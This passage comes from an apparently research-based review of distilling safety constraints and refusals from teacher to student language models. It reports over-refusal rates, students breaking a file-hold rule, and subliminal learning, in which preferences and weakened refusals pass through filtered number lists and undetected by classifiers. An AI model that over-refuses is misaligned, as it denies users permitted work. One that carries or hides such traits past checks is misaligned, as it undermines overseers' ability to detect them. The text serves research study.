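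| Wrong rule a student might learn | What contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Keep every file with a hold tag | The teacher deletes the file whose hold is lifted |
| Repeat the last decision about a tagged file | The teacher deletes one tagged file and keeps another in the same queue |
| Delete the first tagged file and keep the second | In other queues the file under hold comes first |
| Keep certain files, whatever their status | In the mirror queue the same file's hold is lifted, and the teacher deletes it |
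| Keep whatever comes seventh | The positions vary between queues |
| Stop deleting files | The teacher deletes the ordinary file |

The training set had 2,808 examples, and training each of the smaller students took less than an hour on one graphics card. As a last check, the method rejects a student that completes fewer ordinary items than before, or asks the user about them more often, by more than a preset margin.

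### What the training changed

Tian and colleagues trained eleven students this way. On new queues of the same three types, nine left the restricted item alone in every run after a look-alike. Of the other two, GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 99.9% of runs and Gemma-4-E4B in 99.99%.

The training reduced violations without increasing over-refusal. All eleven students carried out the request on the look-alike at least as often as before, and Qwen3.5-4B went from doing so in about two-thirds of runs to nearly all of them.

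The rule also carried over to two new types of queue, in which the model approves weekly timesheets or sends out maintenance orders. Training removed most or all of the effect there in eight of the eleven students. It failed in Nemotron-Cascade-2, where it removed only about 9%. The result was unclear for Jais-3-7B and MiniCPM5-2B, which made few errors on the new queues even before training. The same generator produced all the queues, and the new types have the same structure as the old ones, with a marking that some authority can lift. The test therefore shows that what the students learned extends beyond three specific rules, but not that they could handle a rule with a different structure.

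The experiment does not include a student that trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, which would be the plainest form of distillation. The nearest comparison comes from changing one part of the method at a time. These are the shares of runs in which three students left the restricted item alone after a look-alike:

| Student | Before training | Full method | No look-alike in the training queues | Teacher with the flaw |
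|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

When trained without look-alikes, the Qwen students improved a good deal, but granite ended up much worse than before training, and it is not clear why. Compared with the full method, the forbidden action was typically 15 to 42 times as likely in the Qwen students and more than a thousand times as likely in granite. A developer who trained only on files under hold might therefore get a partly working rule in one student and make another worse.

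Training on only four of the teacher's replies protected the students as well as training on all of them, and took less than a quarter of the time. For this rule, then, the look-alikes and the teacher made the students safe, and the choice of turns only saved computing time.

The last column shows the results when the teacher has the flaw. Tian and colleagues took conversations from Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected of the 13 models, and kept only its actions. Students trained on these actions picked up the flaw and became far less safe than before, sometimes breaking the rule even when the queue held no look-alike. Students trained on Qwen3.8-27B's actions alone made no violations, so the difference came from the teachers' decisions and not their wording.

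A teacher can also be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) pairs agent tasks that share the same tools and workflow. One version looks routine but includes an unauthorised action, and the other looks risky but is fully authorised. Qwen3.8-27B blocked 97.4% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 37.1% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may reflect limited skill rather than excessive caution. Even so, a model that handles lifted holds almost perfectly can be a poor teacher for a different rule, so a developer would have to check it on both sides of the boundary being taught.

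Prompting was less reliable. A prompt telling the models to check each item's status removed most of the effect in one experiment but made the models ask the user more often, and it did not work in a second experiment.

### Side effects and the size of the students

Tian and colleagues compared each student with an earlier version of itself on three tests and set a margin for each test in advance. A student passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its loss stayed below the margin. The margin was 4 points for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 5 points for both IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and XSTest. According to *XSTest* (2023), models refuse the test's safe requests because they react too strongly to particular words.

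All eleven students passed on MMLU-Pro and XSTest. MiniCPM5-2B even refused 11.6 points fewer of the safe XSTest requests than before.

Nine students passed on IFEval, but GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.1 points (interval 0.6 to 7.6), so it almost certainly got worse at following instructions, possibly by more than the margin. Qwen3.5-4B passed in one run, but its interval reached 5.18 in a second. Jais-3-7B only just passed, at 4.99. Tian and colleagues therefore claim that general ability held up on MMLU-Pro and XSTest, but make no such claim for IFEval.

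The margins are also fairly wide. With a margin of 2 points on MMLU-Pro, only five of the eleven students would have passed in every run. For most of the others, the data neither show a loss nor rule one out. GLM-4.7-Flash is again the exception, because it lost 2.0 points and the interval excluded zero.

Five of the eleven students have more parameters than Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27.8 billion, so the results are only partly about passing a rule to a smaller model. Four of those five activate only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the compute they need, but EXAONE-4.5-33B uses all of its 34 billion. The other six students have between 2.5 and 9.7 billion parameters, and all of them were safe in at least 99.99% of runs on the three types of queue they had trained on. Small size therefore does not seem to have been an obstacle for this rule.

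### Refusals that made students less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, also used sampled-text distillation and LoRA adapters to pass on a restriction, with ten times as many examples, and got the opposite result. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages and trained three students on its replies. They then tested the students on 315 other harmful prompts in each of ten languages. The table gives the share of these prompts that drew an unsafe answer:

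| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Training on all the replies made Gemma 16.6 points worse. Zhang and colleagues got rates between 18.8% and 21.6% when they repeated Gemma's training, and 19.8% when they trained all of its weights instead of an adapter. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent across repeated runs, but Llama's was not. Four Llama runs gave rates between 11.7% and 13.9%, on either side of its starting rate. Students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, so the small size of the main students does not explain the result.

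Zhang and colleagues blame borderline refusals for much of the problem. They had another model sort o1-mini's replies, and it classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as borderline. A borderline reply is technically safe but discusses the sensitive topic in depth. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment before explaining that the regime's crimes outweighed any such benefit. The Gemma student listed Hitler's ideas and why they had appealed to people, and left out most of the condemnation.

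In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) took a Llama 2 chat model that refused harmful requests and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. The model then answered 13% of harmful requests when the examples were chosen at random, and 71% when they were the ones whose internal representations were closest to those of harmful examples. Many of the closest examples were lists or maths problems, which suggests that an example's form, as well as its subject, can weaken refusals.

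Training on simple refusals alone made Qwen and Llama safer than before training, and roughly halved Gemma's rate without bringing it back to 5%. Borderline replies were probably one cause of the damage, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. The sorting counted lists and bullet points as signs of a borderline reply, so it mixed the content of a reply with its layout. Keeping only simple refusals also removed the remaining 10% of replies, which included irrelevant answers and any in which o1-mini complied with the harmful request. Removing compliant answers would make the students safer regardless of the effect of borderline replies.

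A lower rate of unsafe answers is not always an improvement. After training on all the replies, Llama gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in three of four runs, but its share of safe answers also fell, from 77% to 71–72%, because more of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

The students also got worse at maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%. Training on simple refusals alone left them at 61.5% and 87.7%, so the borderline replies did not cause the loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task weakens other abilities. All of the training prompts were harmful requests, and no example reinforced the students' maths.

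### Close cases with clear answers

Examples near the boundary made the students safer in the queue experiment and less safe in the multilingual one. The queue experiment paired similar requests with opposite answers. Two files differ only in whether a hold is still in force, and the teacher deletes one and keeps the other. In the multilingual experiment, o1-mini's answers were themselves borderline, and a student can learn from them to discuss the forbidden subject at length. Together the two studies suggest that a developer should choose requests that are hard to tell apart and keep only answers that fall clearly on one side.

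They differ in too many other ways to establish this. The queue students choose among three actions in a fixed format, while the multilingual students write free text. An active hold is visible in a file's record, but nothing comparable marks a request as harmful. The teachers and most of the students are different, and the multilingual training set has no harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Adding some might have helped or made no difference.

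López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested that change while keeping the student the same. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Instead of using a larger teacher, they generated the training refusals by giving Qwen3-8B itself an added instruction to refuse. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate from 9% to 85% on the targeted requests, but also from 2% to 74% on safe XSTest requests.

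They then wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that the force acted maliciously. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to an otherwise identical training set cut wrong refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a second model, wrong refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7% and correct ones from 85.3% to 81.0%.

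The harmless twins taught the students to distinguish political questions from political manipulation, but not to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones elsewhere. In a matched comparison, Qwen's refusal rate on safe XSTest requests stayed at 13.2% with the twins added, and the second model's rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. For the file assistant, examples of lifted holds would probably not stop a student from keeping a recording of hold music. A student may need separate look-alike examples for each way it could mistake the condition.

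All of these students trained only on answers to copy, but a developer can also show a student what to avoid. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained an agent on its own sessions of banking, travel and office tasks, in which planted text tried to trick it into forbidden actions. A program checked every action against a written policy, and training then raised the probability of compliant sessions relative to rejected ones. Before training, the agent broke a rule in 37.2% of its sessions on new tasks. After training, it did so in 31.9% of sessions if none of the rejected sessions contained a violation, 20.2% if about half did, and 10.3% if all did.

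However, this training made the agent too cautious on travel tasks. Its completion rate on tasks that required it to change something, such as a booking, stayed at about 21% overall but fell from 64.3% to zero for travel. Yu concludes that the program's verdicts are most useful for training when each guarded action appears in both permitted and forbidden contexts.

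## Limiting what the training changes

Paired examples can teach a student where a rule stops, but some of the students trained on them also got slightly worse at following instructions. One possible cause is that the teacher was another model, and training on its text pulls the student towards its phrasing, habits and gaps as well as the rule. A developer can avoid this by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The developer adds something that makes the copy keep files under legal hold, then trains the original to match the copy. If the addition doesn't change how the copy summarises a report, the two models already agree on that task and the training has nothing to correct.

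The addition can be an instruction in the copy's prompt or a change to its internal activations. In either case, the student is trained to behave like the copy without the addition.

### Moving a rule from the prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt the way a teacher behaves with it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this through on-policy distillation with reverse KL, giving the prompt only to the teacher. *PolicyAlign* (2026) applies the same procedure to a written safety policy.

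Ye and colleagues tried it with two system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. One was for answering medical exam questions, and the other was for judging whether a statement, such as a social media post, breaks safety standards. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student. These are the accuracies on 500 new questions for each task:

| Model | Task | Before training | Before training, with the prompt | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on-policy |
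|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

Every trained student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern on maths problems and text games, and suggest that the student also learns from practising on the training questions. The 3B Llama's starting score on safety is below chance, so it probably often failed to give a usable verdict. The prompt may have helped mainly by fixing that.

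Both prompts improve a skill rather than forbid an action, so the results show that a prompt's effect can move into the weights, but not that a prohibition would stay narrow. There is more evidence about side effects from a run in which Ye and colleagues used the safety prompt with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The student improved on safety judgements and kept its medical accuracy, ending about 4 points above a student trained on the teacher's text. Medical accuracy was 56.8% with a frozen teacher, but only 50.0% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's.

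### Training a model on its own refusals

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used the prompted copy's text instead of its probabilities. They worked with reasoning models, which often become less safe when developers train them further on maths and code. They added an instruction to each harmful request they gave the frozen copy: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The copy answered harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety classifier discarded any unsafe answers, and the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for the same model on the rest, leaving out the added instruction.

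Their argument for this extends the one about $g$, the closest rule-abiding model to the original, with passing the classifier as the rule. A student that copies another model has to move further than $g$, and this extra distance is the excess. Call an outside teacher's average excess $G_b$ on harmless prompts and $G_h$ on harmful ones. The model's own answers to harmless prompts have no excess. Its answers to harmful prompts have some, $H$, because the added instruction changes which kinds of refusal are common. If a share $\lambda$ of the prompts is harmful, the model's own answers are closer to the original than the teacher's by

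$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2, $G_b$ is 0.5 nats, $G_h$ is 2 and $H$ is 3, the instruction distorts refusals more than the teacher would. The model's own answers are still closer overall, by 0.2 nats, because they are closer on harmless prompts. This comparison covers only the training targets, and Lee and colleagues note that a closer target does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

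Their results mostly fit the argument. They averaged four failure rates, three for harmful answers and one for refusals of safe XSTest requests. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average fell from 48.2% to 29.7%, while its score on four reasoning tests fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, failures fell from 35.3% to 17.4% and reasoning from 64.9% to 64.4%. SafeChain, which trains on a larger teacher's answers, left the two models with failure rates of 45.3% and 37.6% and lowered reasoning to 39.9% and 60.9%. Training on an outside teacher's answers does not always lower reasoning scores, though. STAR-1, which uses 1,000 selected answers from a larger teacher, left the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at 65.0%, but its failure rate was 25.6%, compared with 17.4% for their method.

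### Scoring the student's own answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) that fixed answers are an inefficient way to train a refusal, even if the model wrote them itself. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a refusal instruction in its prompt, on 500 answers to harmful requests. The two differed most over the first ten tokens and much less after about the thirtieth. The differences were largest at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Training on fixed text gives these tokens no more weight than any others.

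Their method, OPSA, is on-policy distillation with the prompted copy as teacher. For harmful requests, the copy is prompted to refuse and offer no partial help, and for harmless ones, to help and not refuse. The loss is an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, and most of the correction falls on those early tokens without anyone selecting them. For the queue students, Tian and colleagues instead chose four replies per conversation by hand.

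Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and with SafeChain, training all of the models' weights each time. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates: harmful answers on three tests and refusals on two sets of harmless prompts. Their reasoning score averages five maths, science and coding tests. Each cell gives safety, then reasoning:

| Model | Before | SafeChain (larger teacher) | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
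|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA gave the highest safety score on every model. It also raised reasoning scores or kept them within about a point of their starting level on every model except the smallest, which lost 3.7 points.

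The combined score hides a rise in over-refusal. On one of the two harmless sets, from WildJailbreak, the five models refused at most 0.5% of prompts before training and between 7.6% and 20.8% after OPSA. Qwen3-1.7B had the highest rate, up from zero, while its harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 63% to 0.25%. ThinkSafe caused more of these refusals than OPSA on four of the five models. A developer who accepts at most 5% refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would reject all ten students from the two methods. The students learned to refuse beyond the intended condition, even though the teacher had an instruction not to refuse harmless requests.

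In ThinkSafe and OPSA, the developer labels the training prompts and tells the copy which requests are harmful, so the copy does not have to recognise them. The student has to learn to recognise them from the request alone. For the hold rule, this labelling would be easy because the marking is in the file listing.

*EOPSA* (2026) reports two other weaknesses of prompted teachers. Their corrections collapse late in an answer if the student has already begun to comply, and the instruction changes the teacher's style, which dilutes the safety signal with irrelevant tokens. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in separating safety from expressiveness, and recalibrates the teacher before distilling from it.

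### Steering a copy and training on fifty tokens

The three-stage method in *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) changes the copy's activations instead of its prompt, then restricts the loss to a few words.

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a vector, called the refusal direction, added to the input of one layer at every token position. Comparing the model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions gives this vector, which separates the two groups. With the vector added, the copy refuses nearly everything.

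Next, they find the words that the vector affects most. The steered copy writes eight responses to each of the 160 harmless instructions, and they keep the first seven tokens of each (five for Llama models). At each position, they compute for every token in the vocabulary

$$\Delta(v) = \ln \frac{p_T(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

where $p_T$ is the steered copy's probability and $p_0$ the original model's. The 200 tokens with the largest $\Delta$ each receive one vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall form the set $R$. Counting votes prevents a rare token with one extreme ratio from winning a place. Looking only at the first token would select openers such as "Sorry". With seven tokens, the set also includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which belong to the reason for refusing.

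The steered copy has to write these responses. When Li and colleagues used the original Llama-3-8B to write them, the votes went to formatting tokens such as paragraph breaks. The resulting student answered 75% of the harmful requests on one test, up from 1%.

Finally, the student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful instructions, and the loss at each position is

$$L = \sum_{v \in R} p_S(v) \ln \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

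The training data include no harmless requests. With four instructions in a batch and one pass through the data, training takes about 25 updates.

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer, averaged here over seven tests. Capability is the average of five tests of knowledge, instruction following, maths and coding. The last column gives refusals of 805 ordinary harmless instructions:

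| Model | Attack success, before → after | Capability, before → after | Harmless requests refused: before, after, steered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 | 2.2%, 4.0%, 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 | 1.4%, 2.7%, 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 | 2.1%, 2.2%, 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 | 1.6%, 1.2%, 100% |

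The steered Llama copy refused to explain who Larry Page is, saying it could not help with hacking or fraud. The student trained on its scores answered normally, so it did not pick up its teacher's indiscriminate refusals. However, these 805 instructions are ordinary requests, not harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The models already refused more than 90% of harmful requests before training, so there was little room for improvement, and the change for Llama-3-8B is negligible. The capability scores in the table also come from models that always pick the most likely token. When Li and colleagues sampled from the full distribution instead, Llama-3.2-3B's capability fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

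Restricting the loss to 50 tokens reduced side effects. Llama-3.2-3B's maths score fell from 37.6% before training to 29.0% with the loss over the whole vocabulary, but only to 36.8% with the restriction. The restriction made less difference on the other three models. This comparison covers only capability, so it does not show how much the restriction reduced safety.

Li and colleagues also argue that a steered model makes a better teacher than a prompted one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4.59% of harmful requests without a safety instruction, 4.46% with a general one, and none when steered. But Li and colleagues tried only one mild instruction. Fu and colleagues tested 30, of which the least effective turned an unsafe answer into a safe one on about 9% of harmful requests and the most effective on about 78%. The steered model also got its perfect score by refusing harmless requests as well.

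### What the fifty-token loss rewards

A KL divergence is lowest when the student matches its teacher, but only because the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the sum covers only some of the tokens, it can be negative, and a student that matches its teacher exactly no longer has the lowest loss.

With a single token in $R$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's probability is

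$$\frac{d}{dp_S}\left[p_S \ln \frac{p_S}{p_T}\right] = \ln\frac{p_S}{p_T} + 1$$

which is zero when $p_S = p_T / e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. Suppose the steered copy opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.9. A student that also gives it 0.9 has a loss of zero, but one that gives it 0.33 has a loss of −0.33. The same holds for each of the 50 tokens, because any remaining probability can go to tokens outside the set. At the lowest possible loss, the student gives the refusal words only 37% of the probability that the teacher does.

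The loss therefore raises the probability of a refusal word if the student gives it less than 37% of the teacher's probability, and lowers it if the student gives it more. A student that opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time would learn to do so less often. Li and colleagues' students still became safer, probably because training stopped after 25 small updates, long before the loss reached its minimum. Longer training might weaken refusals that already worked.

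Treating every token outside the set as one further outcome would fix this. With $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the total probability that student and teacher give to $R$, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{v \in R} p_S(v) \ln \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} + (1 - P_S) \ln \frac{1 - P_S}{1 - P_T}$$

In the "Sorry" example, the student at 0.33 now has a loss of $-0.33 + 1.27 = 0.94$, and matching the teacher again gives the lowest loss. The student can still divide its remaining probability among other words as it did before.

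Li and colleagues tested a different correction, which rescales the 50 probabilities in each model so that they sum to one. This gives a true divergence, but it constrains only the proportions among the 50 tokens, not their total probability. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.21%, but capability dropped to 66.1. Llama-3.2-3B's score on school maths problems fell from 72.0% to 48.7%. Li and colleagues think training made refusal words too probable, at the expense of all other words.

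### Bringing out a restraint or transferring one

In ThinkSafe, OPSA and SafeSteer, the teacher is an assisted copy of the student. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that a student trained this way cannot become safer than the assisted copy. On this view, these methods bring out a restraint the small model already has and are not evidence that a larger model can pass one on.

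The developers of the methods largely concede this. Li and colleagues state that SafeSteer needs a model that can already refuse, which rules out one fresh from pretraining. Fu and colleagues state that OPSA depends on an ability that the instruction can activate. Their data allow a rough check. Subtracting the share of requests that an instruction turns safe from the model's original rate of harmful answers gives the rate to expect from the prompted copy. These are the rates on HarmBench for instructions of three strengths:

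| Model | Instruction | Expected from the prompted copy | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Weak | 72% | 73% |
| | Medium | 12% | 11% |
| | Strong | 6% | 5% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Weak | 79% | 76% |
| | Medium | 53% | 40% |
| | Strong | 34% | 35% |

In five of the six cases, the student ended within about 3 points of its prompted copy. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B fit less well, but a stronger instruction still gave a safer student. No instruction made R1-Distill-1.5B reliably safe, and its students were not reliably safe either.

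SafeSteer's teacher could not have taught the student when to refuse, since it refuses harmless requests almost as readily as harmful ones. The ability to tell them apart must come from the choice of training prompts and from distinctions the student model already made before this training. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that chat models can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

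The objection matters less if most useful constraints only require a model to do something it already can. An instruction-tuned model can usually read a label, decline a request and ask a question, and many business rules only require it to do one of these where it otherwise would not. In Tian and colleagues' queues, most models already left restricted items alone until a look-alike misled them. For such a rule, a larger teacher might add little except its own habits. A developer can easily check by writing the hold rule into the small model's prompt and testing it on held files and look-alikes. If the prompted model handles both, it can serve as the teacher. It may fail if the rule concerns files that a court would want as evidence, and the developer then needs a teacher with better judgement.

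There is some evidence that distillation from a larger teacher can improve a behaviour when prompting the small model does not. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate English statements into logical formulas, which a program then checks. The small model often left out the symbol for "every". They measured the share of problems it solved on all four attempts. This stayed at 28.9% when they added a rule about the symbol to the model's prompt, although average accuracy rose by 8 points. On-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised the share to 53.2%, or to 70.3% when the teacher's prompt included the rule. Omissions of the symbol fell by 22 points with the rule in the teacher's prompt and by 12 without it.

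The student thus gained far more when the rule was in a larger model's prompt than when it was in its own. But the rule applies to every answer, so it is closer to a style than to a constraint that applies only under certain conditions. Another rule from the same paper, to use one name for each concept, raised the score on a different dataset by 13 points without reducing the naming errors it was meant to prevent. An improved score is therefore weak evidence that the student learned the rule.

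Shang and colleagues used a separate teacher for safety, SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from the start on web text rewritten to be safe. They distilled it on-policy into SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, and then fine-tuned the student on school maths, which tends to erode refusals. Attack success rose to 5.2%, compared with 14.2% for a model with ordinary safety training and 15.8% for a student whose teacher had only that training. The student averaged 48.2% on four ability tests, compared with 27.4% for its teacher, so it did not inherit the teacher's low ability.

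This advantage transferred from the teacher, because it came from the teacher's pretraining, which the student never had. However, all of these students answered fewer than 3% of harmful requests before the maths training. Ordinary methods also produce that restraint, and the teacher added resistance to later training. The effect was weaker in larger Llama students, there was only one such teacher, and none of the ability tests measures over-refusal.

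A direct test would use a rule that a larger model can follow when the rule is in its prompt but the small model cannot, because the small model cannot tell when the rule applies. A developer would train one copy of the small model to imitate its own prompted version and another to imitate the prompted larger model, using the same requests and loss. Neither teacher would be told which requests the rule covers, since each has to work that out itself. A third copy would train on correct decisions without a teacher, to show how much the examples teach by themselves. If the larger model's student made clearly fewer errors than the other two, both on new requests that the rule covers and on new look-alikes that it doesn't, the larger model would have passed on the constraint.

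## What else travels with the constraint

A student that learns the hold rule from a larger model may also learn that model's preferences and habits of judgement, some of which can reach the student through text that seems unrelated to them. Developers usually look for side effects with tests of ability and over-refusal, which do not measure these traits.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) named this effect subliminal learning. They gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the prompt, and it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. Other traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, also passed through numbers, code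 and reasoning traces, though mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) also found the effect in some open models. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered number lists from a teacher with a preference, and a control student on lists from a model without it. When a Qwen2.5-7B teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's lists from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

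The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and it was weaker when passed through chess moves than through numbers. Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named the preferred animal less often than the control did. Training also made Qwen less likely to decline to name a favourite politician, although nobody had targeted that behaviour. Before training, it had declined 20–25% of the time.

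A student can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the exact one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much each of the 30 gained in the student, relative to its starting probability. A teacher that liked emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other candidate gained more than the one the teacher preferred. With 29 competitors, chance alone would give 97%, so the students did pick up a signal, but often for a related trait.

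### Why a shared base model matters

A short calculation shows how unrelated text can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change $\delta$, which includes whatever makes it love owls. On any input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta\theta = \eta J_x^\top J_x \delta$, and so

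$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J_x \delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever $x$ is about, but it may move the student very little in the direction that matters for owls. If the two models have different base weights, no small $\delta$ connects them, so the argument fails.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, find that the student learns to approximate the teacher's steering vector. They computed this vector as the average difference between a model's internal activations with and without the trait prompt. Adding it to the activations can produce the trait without the prompt. They computed a second vector from the change that fine-tuning made in the student. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, while a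 control student's stayed nearly unrelated.

Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, with the prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, how well the vector steered the original model correlated at 0.75 with how much the student learned, and the four animals for which steering had no effect did not transfer at all.

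On this account, adding the "cat" vector changes what a model says about animals and, because of incidental features of its weights, which digits it favours. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the digits, and the preference for cats comes with it. These incidental features differ between models. A vector from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number lists written by Qwen.

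The mechanism may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and absent with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw traits transfer only under low-rank training. The effect depended on the prompt as well. Qwen originally answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. A student was then trained at rank 32, with Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under that prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. When Nief and colleagues switched off the adapter at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished. A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one in its training data could therefore miss a trait that would appear in use.

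### Weakened refusals

A teacher's lack of restraint can travel in the same way. Li and colleagues made a teacher refuse by adding a refusal direction to its activations. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, subtracted such a direction instead, which weakened the teacher's refusals. The teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same original model trained on the answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer:

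| Strength of the subtraction | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They define the transfer ratio as the student's rise over a control student, divided by the teacher's rise over its original self:

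$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{original teacher}}$$

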